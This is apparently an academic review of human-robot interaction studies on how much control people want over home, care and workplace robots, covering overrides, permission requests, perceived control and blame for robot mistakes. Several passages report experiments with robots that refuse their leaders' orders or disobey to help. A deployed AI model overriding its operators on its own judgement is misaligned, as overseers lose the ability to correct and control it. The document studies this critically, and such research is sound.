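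The older adults' answers about influence show how hard it is to judge control from what people say. They said they always followed the robot's reminders in the end, but their average ratings of its influence on them were between 1.8 and 3.6 out of 7. The robot may have told them only to do what they would have done anyway, as one Dutch participant said, or it may have affected them more than they noticed. To find out, researchers would have to compare how many tablets people missed with and without the robot.

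People need more than a mute button to control a machine that moves near their bodies. In *Towards Equitable Robotic Furnishing Agents for Aging-in-Place*, Lee, Seo and colleagues (2026) interviewed four people in their seventies and eighties about a robotic cabinet whose drawers open and close by themselves and a robotic cart that carries things around the home. After watching videos of the furniture, participants often asked for a confirmation before a drawer closed or anything moved, so that they wouldn't be startled or hurt. One wanted the cart to announce how it was going to move, and another wanted to adjust the speed of the drawers.

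However, they didn't want to be asked every time. All four liked the idea of the cart coming to them automatically when both their hands were full, and two wanted the medicine drawer to open by itself, with a spoken reminder, when a dose was due. An opening drawer leaves the person free to take the medicine or not, while a closing drawer can trap their fingers. It is sensible to require permission only for closing the drawer, even though medicine is critical and the usual division is between important and unimportant tasks.

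Four participants are enough to suggest a design but too few to show how common these wishes are. The researchers had already planned for the furniture to ask for confirmation, and they explained how it might be used before asking for opinions, which may have suggested the idea to participants. Participants also only watched videos, so none of them had to confirm every drawer while sorting the laundry. People who steered Sunflower by voice quickly found that sort of control a chore.

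## Efficiency and satisfaction when robots decide at work

At home, people wanted to choose their own appointments but were happy to let a robot find its own way to the living room. Teams at work also have to decide who does which job. In one laboratory experiment, most people preferred to let the robot decide, and the team finished sooner when it did.

### Letting a robot hand out the work

In *Decision-Making Authority, Team Efficiency and Human Worker Satisfaction in Mixed Human-Robot Teams*, Gombolay, Gutierrez and colleagues (2015) simulated a small factory. A participant, a robot and an experimenter acting as a human assistant had to build parts of a Lego model from eight kits. Fetching a kit included checking its contents, and the team had to build each kit within ten minutes of starting to fetch it. The participant and the assistant could both fetch and build. The robot could only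 fetch, and was slower at it than most people.

Each of the 24 participants did the work in three versions, and the order of the versions varied. In one, participants assigned all 16 jobs themselves by writing a list on paper. In another, they chose only their own jobs, and the robot divided the rest between itself and the assistant. In the third, the robot assigned all the jobs using a scheduling program called Tercio. The robot always decided the order of the jobs and told people when to start, so it made some of the decisions even when the participant assigned the work.

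| Who assigned the jobs | Planning | Assembly | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robot | 30 s | 520 s | 550 s |
| Both | 108 s | 564 s | 672 s |
| Participant | 315 s | 582 s | 897 s |

Leaving the whole assignment to the participant made the work take 63% longer. But 285 of the 347 extra seconds went on planning, which a factory wouldn't have to repeat for every batch. If the team used the same plan ten times, the work would take only about 17% longer. Practice might reduce the gap further, since each participant planned for the whole team only once.

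Participants were keenest to work with the robot again when it assigned all the jobs, less keen when they shared the decision, and least keen when they had to assign everything themselves. One participant described planning for three workers as a headache. Participants hadn't been told their times, so they weren't just choosing the version with the best time. The researchers had predicted that people would like the shared version best, because they could pick the jobs they enjoyed without having to plan for everyone.

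It is less certain how far the robot's version beat the shared one. Gombolay and colleagues' first report, published in 2014 under the same title, found a significant difference on two of the 21 questions that people answered after each round, both about the team's performance. The 2015 report has the same participants and times but lists seven questions with a significant difference.

Some participants disliked the robot's version. One found "something soul-sucking about taking the thinking away from the workers", and another expected resentful workers to lose more time than the robot saved. A few suggested that the robot should assign the jobs but let people override it if they became bored or overwhelmed. The experiment didn't include that version.

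In a second experiment, a person took the robot's place, fetching at the robot's slow pace and pretending to plan with pen and paper while Tercio did the real planning. Participants felt that the human teammate understood and respected them more than the robot did, but they were not significantly keener to work with the human again when the human assigned the jobs. Planning may have mattered more for the robot's reputation because the robot was so slow at fetching. If so, participants liked having the robot assign the jobs because it gave the robot something useful to do, and they might have responded very differently to a robot that planned badly.

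### What the Lego task left out

A bad assignment in this experiment delayed the team by some seconds. Nobody could get hurt or had to explain a mistake to a manager. Gombolay and colleagues also point out that their participants were students and young professionals who had no reason to fear that a robot would take their jobs. Each took part in a single 90-minute session. Someone who gets the same dull job from a robot every morning for a year may feel differently about who should assign the work.

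Tercio also had all the information it needed, because the experimenters had timed every participant on every kit beforehand. Real workers often know things that a scheduling program doesn't. *Human-centric digital twins in industry 5.0*, a 2026 review of computer models that mirror a factory and its workers, gives examples such as an unusual product, physical discomfort or a machine behaving oddly. Gombolay and colleagues cite a study in which veterans using rules of thumb planned work on an aircraft carrier's flight deck better than optimisation algorithms did.

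The measured times give a rough idea of how often a worker's knowledge would have to matter for her involvement to save time. Suppose the robot doesn't know that a kit is damaged, and its plan stops the team for an hour. If the worker would always prevent this, having her assign every job saves time overall when the problem would otherwise occur on more than 9.6% of runs (347 ÷ 3,600). The threshold is 3.4% for the shared version, and would be about 0.6% if she only spent 20 seconds checking the robot's plan. The override that a few participants asked for could therefore take much less time than either version in which people assigned jobs, as long as workers kept reading plans that were nearly always fine.

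### Choosing without all the planning

Other researchers have found that workers like to assign tasks themselves. *The best task allocation process is to decide on one's own* (Tausch and Kluge, 2020) reports an online experiment about a fictional production job. Participants who divided the work themselves reported more autonomy and more "task identity", the sense of doing a whole and recognisable piece of work. They never had to carry out a bad plan, which may have made deciding more attractive.

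That can't be the whole explanation, because 25 workers who used a real robot said much the same. According to EAPRIL's *Learning task sharing in human robot interaction* (2022), they liked having authority over who did what, and felt more competent and in control when they had it. Their system used adaptive task sharing. A conventional system works out one best division of labour, usually the fastest or cheapest, while an adaptive one offers several workable divisions and lets the worker choose (Schmidbauer, *Adaptive Task Sharing between Humans and Collaborative Robots*, 2022). Choosing from these options is probably much less effort than writing out 16 assignments on a blank sheet of paper.

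Merlo, Lagomarsino and colleagues (2026), in *Dynamic Human-Robot Role Allocation through Entropy-Based Monitoring and LLM Reasoning*, did without a planning stage. The worker starts on whatever she likes, and the robot finds something else to do. A camera follows her hands and the objects she moves, and a language model turns her spoken requests into numbers. The robot then takes the task with the lowest cost above zero. Leaving out a few details, the cost is

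availability × preference × nearness.

Availability is 0 if the task is finished, isn't possible yet or would get in her way, and 1 otherwise. Preference is 100 if she wants to do the task herself, 0.01 if she wants the robot to do it, and 1 if she hasn't mentioned it. Nearness is highest for objects close to her hand, so the robot tends to take the objects she would have to reach for.

Suppose a screwdriver half a metre from a worker's hand and a wrench a metre away both belong in an open drawer. Their nearness scores are 1 and 0.5, so the robot takes the wrench, which has the lower score. If she says she will put the wrench away herself, its score rises to 50, and the robot takes the screwdriver.

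After an experiment with 14 participants, Merlo and colleagues concluded that this approach could make working with a robot intuitive and engaging without making the work feel more demanding. They chose not to make workers confirm each assignment, because constant requests interrupt the work and become tedious. But their design could annoy workers in another way. If the camera shows that a worker has done a task incorrectly, the system prioritizes that task so that the robot corrects it immediately. A worker who left the wrench on top of the cabinet because she would soon need it again might find that the robot had put it away.

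### A robot that sometimes refuses orders

The robots discussed so far decided who did a job. Schermerhorn and Scheutz (2009), in *Dynamic Robot Autonomy*, studied a robot that could also ignore its leader's orders if necessary to complete the team's mission.

Ten students each led an imaginary expedition to another planet. They walked around a room looking for boxes of a certain colour and solved the multiplication problems inside, which stood for measuring rocks. Their robot, shown on a large screen, was a simulation, but they believed it was a real robot in another room. Only the robot could find a place with good reception and send the results to a spacecraft, and the mission failed if it didn't send them within four minutes. Each student did three runs with a robot that only followed orders and three with one that could also act on its own judgement.

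The independent robot had three goals: obeying its leader, finding a good place to transmit, and sending the data. It gave each goal a priority, calculated as importance × urgency. Obeying had a constant priority of 1,200 × 0.5 = 600. The priority of sending the data grew with the number of seconds that had passed, t:

1,600 × 0.46 × t ÷ 240.

This exceeds 600 after about 196 seconds, when the robot would start transmitting even if its leader wanted something else. At 150 seconds, it would begin looking for a good place. The robot announced that time was running out and gave the reason if it refused an order.

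| Average | Robot that only followed orders | Robot that could act alone |
|---|---|---|
| Successful transmissions, out of 3 | 0.8 | 2.6 |
| Problems solved | 6.4 | 6.4 |
| Problems solved correctly | 3.5 | 4.5 |
| Commands from the leader | 79.9 | 54.4 |
| "Helpful" (1 to 9) | 3.4 | 7.3 |
| "Acted like a member of the team" (1 to 9) | 3.5 | 7.0 |
| "Appeared to disobey my commands" (1 to 9) | 4.7 | 4.6 |

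The independent robot rescued most of the missions that would otherwise have failed. It didn't help people work faster, and the gain in accuracy was too small to be statistically significant with ten participants. A reminder alone would probably not have done as well, because people still forgot to transmit even though the robot called out the remaining time every 30 seconds.

The robot refused orders from nine of the ten students, yet they didn't rate it as more disobedient than the one that always obeyed. The students wanted the data sent, and the robot was still working toward that when it refused. It was also right every time, because the researchers had fixed the mission and the deadline in advance. Schermerhorn and Scheutz planned to test a robot whose independent decisions harmed the team, and they suspected that people would be less relaxed about a disobedient robot in the same room.

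For up to 90 seconds of each run, the students also could not override the robot. This does little harm when the robot is sending data a bit early, but it would be much more worrying if the robot were lifting a patient and had misunderstood what the nurse wanted.

### What workers expect from a robot they haven't used

For *Workers expect basic social skills but limited autonomy from future robots*, Retzer and Niessen interviewed 20 German-speaking workers. Five worked in hospitality, five at a firm that builds prototypes, and ten in care facilities. None had relevant experience working with robots.

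Participants' views on whether people or robots should gather information, analyse it and choose an action covered almost the whole ten-level scale. One care worker wanted to give an order, hear back from the robot and then give the next order. Someone in manufacturing said, "The more autonomous, the better." On average, care workers wanted robots to have the least autonomy, and they also raised the most serious concerns about ethics and privacy. Hospitality workers said less about the subject and avoided both extremes. These differences are only suggestive because each industry had just five to ten participants.

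The workers in manufacturing and care agreed more about what should happen once someone had chosen a task. Their preferences clustered around level 8, at which the robot carries out the task and reports only if asked. Even the strictest workers allowed it some freedom. This matches what people wanted at home. But a vague order still leaves the robot with choices. If a nurse says "Get Mr Weber ready for lunch", the robot may have to decide whether to wake him.

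Care workers also wanted a reliable record of everything the robot had done during a shift. This is compatible with level 8 if they can look at the record whenever they like.

Retzer and Niessen found it useful to describe the choice to workers as one between control with interruptions and an uninterrupted workflow. This points out a drawback of control that people may overlook when they imagine a robot. But it leaves out mistakes, which some workers worry about more than interruptions. People who have never worked with a robot may also struggle to say how many interruptions they would put up with. An interviewer could make the choice more concrete by asking whether they would answer 12 questions a shift to catch one mistake a month.

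Firefighters were much more worried about mistakes. In *Mutual Shaping in Swarm Robotics*, Carrillo-Zapata, Milner and colleagues (2020) discussed robot swarms (large groups of simple robots that work together) with 23 people from fire and rescue services in the UK and Spain. Afterwards, all but one said they would be very or extremely likely to accept help from robots. They wanted robots to find casualties, map buildings and relay radio messages. When asked how the robots should operate, 15 chose semi-autonomy.

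Participants did not want robots to make decisions at a fire. A robot might, for instance, open a window and let in fresh air that could feed the flames. One participant imagined the headlines if firefighters stood outside while robots made mistakes, and thought that a single failure could outweigh a thousand successes. The Lego task involved no such risk to anyone's reputation.

The same researchers found fewer objections to robots in storage. Most of the people they interviewed liked the idea of a swarm that sorted and fetched stock, and many wanted it to order new items automatically, which would involve spending money. However, a charity shop would let the robots sort donations but not price them, and a large retailer rejected the swarm because it would have no central control. Bridge inspectors welcomed pictures of hard-to-reach places but doubted that a robot could judge how serious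 a defect was.

Carrillo-Zapata and colleagues call the work that people wanted to keep "the art of the profession". This suggests that the Lego builders gave up control so readily partly because they had no professional skill in assigning kits and no reason to be proud of doing it well.

*Views on Using Social Robots in Professional Caregiving* (Busse, Kernebeck and colleagues, 2021) reports on a workshop in Zurich where 88 people, including health professionals, students, patient advocates and software developers, discussed four possible futures for care. These ranged from care without technology to care by robots alone. Most participants wanted human carers supported by robots. They feared that a robot working alone might make standardised decisions that patients couldn't control, and they assumed that patients' acceptance would depend partly on how much decision-making power the robot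 had.

The workshop didn't test this assumption about patients. Poulsen and Burmeister came a little closer in a study summarised by Busse and colleagues, in which they showed people scenarios where a care robot adapted its decisions to the values of the person it was looking after. Respondents found the robot trustworthy, but 82% wanted to be able to change how it made decisions.

### Why the results differ

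| Study | What the robot might decide | Cost of a bad decision | Had people used the robot? | What they preferred |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gombolay and colleagues | Who fetches and who builds | Lost seconds | Yes | The robot decides |
| Schermerhorn and Scheutz | When to stop obeying and send the data | A failed game | Yes, on a screen | A robot that can decide |
| EAPRIL | How to divide the work | Probably some lost time | Yes | The worker decides |
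| Retzer and Niessen | What to do next | In care, harm to a patient | No | Views differ, with least autonomy in care |
| Carrillo-Zapata and colleagues, on firefighting | What to do at a fire | Possibly deaths | No | People decide |

The stakes explain much of this. People let a robot make decisions about Lego and an imaginary planet, but not about a burning building. Low stakes could also explain why storage workers would let robots order stock, since a shop can usually sell or return any excess.

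The stage of the task only partly explains people's preferences. It fits the interviews, where people were happier to let a robot carry out a task than to let it choose one. But the Lego builders preferred to let the robot decide who fetches and who builds, which is also a choice of action.

People's experience with the robot might matter because it shows them how much work deciding takes. The Lego builders had to spend five minutes planning, while someone in an interview can ask for full control without doing any work. But the workers in the EAPRIL study had used a robot and still wanted to decide. So did many engineers at the DARPA Robotics Challenge, a contest in which robots performed tasks in a mock disaster. These engineers knew their robots well, including how often the robots failed. The most common strategy at the contest was for a supervisor to approve a small set of actions at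 each step, according to an analysis by Murphy that Gombolay and colleagues cite.

A combination of these reasons fits best. People seem willing to let a robot make a decision if the decision is tedious, the robot makes it well and little depends on it. The Lego task met all three conditions. Choosing from a few ready-made divisions of labour isn't tedious, which may be why the EAPRIL workers were happy to keep making that choice themselves.

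These studies can't show which condition matters most, because people had used the robot only where the stakes were low. A better test would run for several weeks in a care home. A robot would assign the laundry rounds on some days and the staff would assign them on others, with a few deliberately poor plans mixed in. If the staff came to prefer the robot's laundry plans, the researchers could then ask them whether they would let it set the order of their patient visits.

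## Whether feeling in control makes people accept a robot

Most people let the robot carry the biscuits and assign the Lego kits, even though this left them with less control. The usual argument for overrides and permission requests seems to predict the opposite. It has three links:

1. An override or a permission request makes people feel more in control.
2. People who feel in control find the robot less threatening.
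3. People who find the robot less threatening are more willing to accept it.

The second link draws on the theory of reactance, the urge to push back when something restricts your freedom. *A Compliance–Reactance Framework for Evaluating Human-Robot Interaction* connects reactance to a lack of trust and to the bad feeling that follows a threat to people's freedom of choice. On this view, the owner of the tablet robot accepts it partly because, with a stop button, she still feels in control of her kitchen.

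### Having control and feeling it

How much control people feel doesn't depend only on how much they have. In *Attribution of intentional agency towards robots reduces one's own sense of agency* (Ciardo et al., 2020), people did a task alone or alongside a robot. When they acted successfully, they felt less control over the outcome if the robot could also have acted, even though it hadn't. This drop disappeared when the robot was replaced with an air pump that affected the task in the same way but passively. So the owner might feel less in control just because something in her kitchen could act by itself, even if she can stop it at any time.

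What a robot displays can also change how much control people feel they have. In a study of delivery robots by Yu and colleagues, summarised by Glawe, Schmeckel and colleagues (2026), pedestrians had a stronger sense of agency when they could see the robot's predicted path. Their sense of agency fell when the display showed the path the robot predicted for them, which they felt pressure to follow although nobody had told them to.

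In a 2020 Austrian experiment, 102 participants each watched one of two videos of a worker and a robot assembling a mixer, and answered questions as if they were the worker. In one video, the worker decided the order of the steps and the robot waited for commands. In the other, the robot decided the order and told the worker what to do, and the worker could only veto its decisions. The researchers analysed 92 people's answers, after excluding one outlier and nine people whose ratings of the robot's autonomy didn't fit the video they had watched.

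The more autonomous people thought the robot was, the less they felt in control (a correlation of −0.42). Being able to veto the robot's decisions evidently didn't make up for no longer leading. The veto may still have helped a little, but this can't be checked because neither video showed a robot that gave orders and allowed no veto.

### From control to attitudes

The Austrian experiment also provides some of the best support for the argument. People who felt more in control rated the robot more favourably, although the correlation was only 0.28, which accounts for about 8% of the differences between people. On three of the four measures of attitude, people who saw the robot as highly autonomous had worse attitudes only if they also felt little control. People may therefore accept an autonomous robot as long as they feel they can still determine what happens.

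However, the researchers measured perceived control with two questions after the video and didn't vary it separately. Someone who already dislikes robots may say they felt less in control for that reason. The researchers also didn't ask whether this robot threatened the worker's freedom, so the idea that such a threat links control to attitudes is still a guess based on theory.

Even if both correlations reflect causes, not much of the effect gets through. In a simple chain, the strengths of the links multiply:

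(−0.42) × (−0.28) ≈ 0.12.

That is the correlation to expect between seeing a robot as autonomous and disliking it, if perceived autonomy affects dislike only through perceived control. A study would need about 560 people, six times as many as this one had, for an 80% chance of detecting it. This may be why the study found no direct association.

In *Robocalypse?*, people who imagined a more autonomous robot rated its behaviour as slightly more socially acceptable than people who imagined a less autonomous one (5.0 compared with 4.5, a difference of 0.30 standard deviations). The two robots didn't seem very different in autonomy, though, so this is only mild evidence against the argument that autonomy threatens people.

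### Robots that disobey and help

A robot that ignores an order directly takes away the user's control. *The Influence of Robot Autonomy on Sense of Control and Trust* (Woźniak, De Tommaso and colleagues, 2026) reports four online experiments in which participants chose boxes worth points for an on-screen robot to collect. Some robots could disobey. A helpful robot did so to get the participant a better result, while a "same-outcome" robot did so without changing the result. The first two experiments also included a robot that always obeyed and one that behaved at random. The last two separated helpful robots that won extra points from those that avoided losses.

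Participants then played a trust game, in which a player typically decides how much to entrust to a partner who might give nothing back. They generally trusted the helpful robots more than the same-outcome ones, except for a robot that avoided losses unreliably.

Woźniak and colleagues report that trust was unrelated to perceived control. Their *Supplementary Materials S3* (2026) give the correlation for each robot.

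| Robot | Experiment 1 | Experiment 2 | Experiment 3 | Experiment 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always obeys | −0.02 | 0.23 | – | – |
| Behaves at random | 0.13 | 0.11 | – | – |
| Disobeys, same outcome | **0.46** | 0.17 | 0.14 | **0.36** |
| Disobeys to help | 0.07 | −0.04 | – | – |
| Disobeys to win extra points | – | – | −0.06 | 0.26 |
| Disobeys to avoid a loss | – | – | 0.21 | 0.20 |

Control and trust could be weakly linked, so "unrelated" is slightly too strong. Eleven of the 14 correlations are positive, and they average 0.16. Judging by the p-values, each experiment had about 40 participants, and an experiment of that size would fail to detect a true correlation of 0.2 about three times in four. A strong link would almost certainly have shown up more often.

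In the first two experiments, trust correlated more strongly with joint agency, the feeling of having done something together with the robot, than with perceived control (0.31 versus 0.14 on average). People may care more about whether a robot is working with them than about whether they control it. But participants disagreed about helpful disobedience. Their ratings of joint agency and of the robot's cooperativeness formed two clusters, so an average would describe few of them.

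Perceived control varied with which other robots were in the experiment. When the obedient and random robots were included, people felt more in control with the same-outcome robot than with the helpful one. In the last two experiments, which left those robots out, people felt more in control with the helpful robot. A designer who measures perceived control for a single robot may therefore get a score that isn't comparable with one from another study.

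A robot can also keep people's trust by explaining itself, without giving them more control. Kox, van den Boogaard and Turjaka (2024) found that when a robot did something unexpected, trust fell if the robot was not very transparent but stayed stable if it was more transparent. A bad outcome affected trust in both cases, so explanations didn't make up for poor results. In Schermerhorn and Scheutz's experiment, the robot that students forgave for refusing their orders also gave its reasons, and it was always right.

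### A little control over a forecast

The strongest evidence that control increases use comes from research on forecasting rather than on robots. People often stop using an algorithm after seeing it make mistakes, even if it is more accurate than they are. *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2018) tested whether people would use such an algorithm if they could change its answers.

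In their first study, 288 people predicted how 20 real school students had ranked on a maths test, from 0 to 100, and could earn up to $5 for accuracy. They could rely on their own forecasts or use a statistical model that they knew was off by 17.5 points on average. One group had to take the model's forecasts as they were. A second could move each forecast by up to 10 points, and a third could change 10 of the 20 forecasts as much as they liked. (A fourth group saw every forecast and could use it however they wanted.)

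Dietvorst and colleagues found that people were considerably more likely to choose a forecasting algorithm if they could modify its forecasts, and they made better forecasts as a result. In a second study, the size of the change they could make hardly mattered, and the researchers concluded that people wanted some control over the outcome rather than more control. In a third study, being able to modify the forecasts also made people more satisfied, more likely to believe that the algorithm was better, and more likely to choose an algorithm for later forecasts.

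A 10-point adjustment can't fix a serious mistake, because a forecast that is 40 points out will still be at least 30 points out afterwards. People also chose whether to use the model before they saw its forecasts for the 20 students, so the option of changing a forecast attracted them, whether or not they later needed it.

This suggests that an override can make people more willing to use a robot even if they rarely use the override. A manufacturer that removed a stop button because logs showed only two presses a year might lose customers who would never have pressed it. The idea also fits Terashima and colleagues' restaurant study, where customers with a failure button were less anxious although few pressed it. The effect may not be limited to algorithms, since Dietvorst and colleagues found that people also preferred another person's forecasts when they could modify them.

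But adjusting a number is much easier than stopping a robot. The forecasters could take their time over each student, while the owner has seconds to notice that the robot is holding the wrong box. The forecasters' mistakes also cost them a few dollars at most. Someone whose husband could be harmed might not accept an adjustment that leaves most of the error in place.

Letting people adjust an algorithm's recommendations can increase its use without improving their decisions. In an online prediction experiment reported in *Putting a human in the loop* (Sele and Chugunova, 2024), 292 people chose between recommendations from an algorithm and from an equally accurate person. They chose the algorithm 66% of the time, and this preference rose by seven percentage points if they could monitor and adjust the recommendations, but accuracy fell. People were less likely to intervene when a recommendation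 was among the least accurate, which is when they should have intervened.

The two experiments probably had different results because the alternatives to the algorithm differed. Dietvorst and colleagues' participants would otherwise have used their own, weaker forecasts, so persuading them to use the model helped. In the other experiment, the alternative was just as accurate as the algorithm, so persuading people to use the algorithm gained nothing and poor adjustments could only do harm. Similarly, if a home robot's owner often forgets to give her husband his tablet, an override that persuades her to use the robot may help him even if she never stops a mistake. If she rarely forgets, the override could make him worse off.

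### Would a disconnected button work as well?

If people accept a robot because they *feel* in control, a manufacturer could get the same result with a disconnected stop button. Research on stress suggests this could work for a while, since believing you have control can be calming even when you don't.

To find out whether real or felt control matters, researchers would have to vary them separately:

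| | Owner believes she can stop the robot | Owner doesn't believe it |
|---|---|---|
| She can stop it | A working button that she has tried | A working voice command that nobody mentioned |
| She can't stop it | A disconnected button | No button |

If only the feeling matters, acceptance should be higher in the first column and should not differ between the two rows. If real control also matters, acceptance should be lower with the disconnected button than with the working one, at least after the robot makes a mistake. None of the experiments above made this comparison. Dietvorst and colleagues' participants had a little real control, while people in the Austrian experiment only imagined having a veto.

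The length of the study would also affect the answer. Suppose the owner needs to stop the robot on one day in 200. In a two-week trial, she has only a 7% chance of discovering that the button doesn't work. Over two years, the chance is 97%, and she might find out only when the robot has already put a second tablet in her husband's mouth. A short trial could therefore make the disconnected button look as good as the real one, even though nearly every owner would eventually find out that it doesn't work.

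Acceptance gained in this way is bad for the people who give it. If a disconnected button persuades seven more households in a hundred to buy the robot, those households have to live with mistakes they can't stop. A working override that nobody knows about is a less serious problem, but it is wasted, because it can't reassure anyone and people won't use it when they need it.

### When the patient says no

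In the box-collecting game, the robot's disobedience benefited the person it disobeyed. But in a care home, one person may own the robot, another may give it orders, and a third may have to live with what it does.

In *Moral psychology of nursing robots* (Laakasuo, Palomäki and colleagues, 2022), participants read a story set in 2035 about a patient who refuses medication. The supervising doctor has told the nurse to make sure the patient takes it, but the nurse has information suggesting that it isn't absolutely necessary. Depending on the version, the nurse is a human or a robot, and either medicates the patient by force or leaves them alone. Participants rated the nurse's decision on ten moral questions, and the researchers combined the ratings into a score from 1 to 7.

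In each of the four main experiments, with 135, 981, 267 and 500 people, participants approved less of a robot nurse that used force than of a human nurse who did. The gap was between about 0.6 and 1.0 points in the first three. It remained whether the story described the nurse as competent or incompetent, whether the patient was alive or dead the next day, and whether the doctor was a human or an AI. Participants generally rated nurses who disobeyed the doctor higher than those who used force, and they rated robots that disobeyed about the same as humans who did. They approved more of disobedience when the doctor was an AI.

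These ratings measure moral approval, and someone can approve of a robot's decision without wanting the robot in their home. The story also said that the patient could manage without the drug, which made refusal easier to defend. In earlier research that Laakasuo and colleagues cite, people's views depended on how ill the patient was and on whether the robot used force or only repeated its request.

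The robot that people preferred gave the patient more control and the doctor less, so the results support the usual argument only if it refers to the patient's control. But respecting the patient always meant disobeying the doctor, so the experiments can't show whether people valued the respect or the disobedience. The researchers also suggest that people may simply like humane treatment. A story in which the patient asks for a painkiller and the doctor forbids it would help, because the robot could then obey the doctor without forcing anything on the patient.

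Laakasuo and colleagues also interviewed 30 residents of Finnish care homes, aged 69 to 97, about the robot that used force. Many were so concerned about the patient's loss of autonomy that they forgot a robot was involved. Residents who still managed most daily activities on their own felt this threat more strongly than the few who needed the most care. The interviews support the middle step of the argument, at least for people who imagine themselves as the patient. Many residents also said a human nurse could at least explain the decision or ask the doctor what the order meant.

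Suppose a robot offers its owner's husband a tablet, he pushes it away, and she tells the robot to keep trying. If it obeys, she has more control and he has less. A customer survey sent only to her would show that the robot does what she wants, but not whether he accepts it. Researchers studying acceptance should therefore survey both the person who gives the orders and the person affected by them.

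It helps to separate the power to stop a robot from the power to make it act on someone. If the husband may refuse a tablet under any setting, his wife can't have the power to make the robot force him to take it. This won't settle every case, because he may refuse a drug he badly needs and has forgotten about. The robot could then tell his wife, who can explain it to him the way the residents wanted a nurse to. If she is out and the drug is urgent, the robot needs to contact someone else who can come.

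### What 22 studies measured

Glawe and colleagues searched five databases for experiments, surveys and interviews on how robots affect people's autonomy (their freedom to act in line with their own wishes) or sense of agency. Of the 728 records they found, 22 were suitable studies, published between 2011 and early 2024. Fifteen used questionnaires, and one of these also measured intentional binding (how people judge the time between an action and its effect). Four measured only intentional binding, and three used interviews.

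The questionnaires on agency and autonomy varied a great deal, and perceived control was the main thing they had in common. Two studies measured sense of agency with a single question about control, while others asked about free will, responsibility or being oneself. Only two of the 22 studies used the same established questionnaire, and four did not define what they were measuring.

Glawe and colleagues also found no clear trend in any of the five clusters of possible influences they examined, such as how a robot communicates and how well it adapts to its user. Hospitality workers whose jobs involved service robots reported more autonomy, but children felt less autonomy when they tutored a robot than when they tutored a person. In one study, workers felt most autonomous when a robot helped only as needed, rather than constantly or not at all. In another, giving people choices made no noticeable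 difference. The studies were too different to combine in a meta-analysis.

The review also left out robots that need a human operator, so it can't show whether steering a robot makes people feel more in control. Its 22 studies cover the first step of the argument but provide very little evidence on the last, which is whether people accept the robot. Only one study included an open question about whether people would want to use the robots and why.

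### Liking it, trusting it and still using it

Feeling in control could affect people's stated preferences, their trust and their continued use of a robot differently. The Austrian experiment measured attitudes, and the box-collecting game measured trust. Dietvorst and colleagues came closest to measuring use, because people had to choose a forecasting method with money at stake, but the choice covered only a single session.

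People's trust in a robot or software agent often changes little with its autonomy. In *Effects of Perceived Robot Autonomy and Personal Differences on Trust*, people who met a humanoid robot rated its sincerity differently depending on how autonomous it seemed, but no other aspect of trust changed significantly. *Teammates Instead of Tools* found no significant difference in trust between levels of autonomy when people worked with a team of software agents, although participants felt more involved in decisions when they did the identification work themselves.

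Reliability seems to matter more than feeling in control, at least for medicine. The review *Artificial Intelligence and Assistive Robotics in Healthcare Services* describes a study in which older adults liked a robot that behaved warmly, but trusted it much less after it made a mistake with medication, and its warmth didn't reduce that loss of trust. Those who trusted the robot more were also more willing to have it at home. A designer with a limited budget might therefore gain more acceptance by preventing medication mistakes than by adding another way for users to feel in control, though a good override can help with both.

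How much control people want may also change over time. Koay, Syrdal and colleagues found in *Living with robots* (2007) that people preferred more control as they got used to a robot over repeated meetings. If that also happens at home, an owner who happily lets the robot decide in the first week may want more say by the third month. She might then change the settings or stop using the robot, which a one-day experiment would not show.

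## Who is responsible for what the robot does

An owner can have a stop button, or have agreed to a task, without ever having had a real chance to prevent the robot's mistake. Yet when a robot hands someone the wrong tablet, its maker can argue that the owner is responsible because she had a stop button or had agreed to the task. People reason in a similar way about someone who signs a contract without reading it.

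"Responsible" has several meanings here. A person may be to blame because she did something wrong. She may be answerable, meaning she has to explain what happened and help put it right. Or she may be liable, meaning she has to pay for the harm. A hospital can be liable for an error even if none of its staff are to blame. The argument about the stop button is mainly about blame.

### What a yes has to involve

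Approving an action, or failing to stop it, makes a person blameworthy only if she

- understood what the robot was about to do and what could go wrong
- had enough time to decide and respond
- had the authority and the means to refuse
- could refuse without penalty.

This expands on Aristotle's idea that people deserve blame for what they do knowingly and without being forced.

A person needs enough time to override a robot. Time can also be too short for permission requests, because although the robot waits for an answer, an employer may not allow enough time to consider it. Suppose a nurse gets 120 requests in a shift and needs 20 seconds to read each one properly, or 40 minutes in total. If the rota leaves her ten minutes, she has five seconds per request, and anyone could tell from the rota alone that she can't be reading them properly.

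A person may also lack the authority or means to refuse a request that looks like a free choice. A care assistant may be allowed to say yes to the robot but have to find a doctor before saying no. A screen may offer only "yes" and "remind me later". If the ward manager counts every refusal as a delay and asks staff to explain it, refusing carries a penalty even when the "no" button works.

### Three ways to get the wrong box

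Suppose the robot brings the owner's husband her blood-pressure tablets instead of his vitamins, and he swallows one. The table gives three versions of this incident.

| | Approved after a clear request | Approved by habit | Owner asleep |
|---|---|---|---|
| What happened | The robot showed her a photo of the box, with her name on the label, and she studied it before saying yes | It showed her the same photo, in the fifteenth request that morning, and she tapped "yes" in half a second | It sent an announcement to her phone and went ahead |
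| Did she understand? | She had what she needed to | No, although the facts were on the screen | No |
| Did she have time? | Yes | Yes | No |
| Could she refuse? | Yes | Yes | Only if she had been awake |
| Would refusing have brought a penalty? | No | No | No |
| Is she to blame? | Partly | Perhaps, for letting the habit form | Not for what she did that morning |

In the first version, she deserves some of the blame because she had the label in front of her. The maker is also to blame because its robot chose the wrong box, and one party's mistake doesn't make another less responsible.

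Her approval also covers only what the request described. Suppose the photo had shown his vitamins, she had agreed, and the arm had then picked up the box next to them. The robot would have done something she hadn't approved, so she wouldn't be to blame at all. A log that recorded only "approved" would look the same in both cases.

Responsibility is harder to judge when the owner says yes out of habit. She didn't understand what she was approving, but ignorance is a poor excuse for someone who could have read the screen. Philosophers often trace such failures back to an earlier choice. A drunk driver may be unable to brake in time, but chose to drink before driving. The owner's earlier choice is much less clear. If she knew that she had stopped reading and could have turned off the questions about curtains, she is partly responsible for the result. If the maker chose "always ask" as the default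 and could see from its data that owners were answering in half a second, it was better placed than she was to notice the habit and do something about it.

Tracing also matters when she is asleep. She couldn't have stopped the robot that morning, so it is irrelevant that the button worked. But if she had chosen to let it handle medicine overnight, after a clear warning that it would act even if nobody responded, she took a risk on her husband's behalf and is partly to blame. If the robot came with that setting and nobody explained it, she isn't to blame. Buying a robot doesn't seem enough to make someone responsible for it if they couldn't have known how it would behave, though some of Yang and colleagues' participants thought it was.

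### Whether people can give informed consent to a social robot

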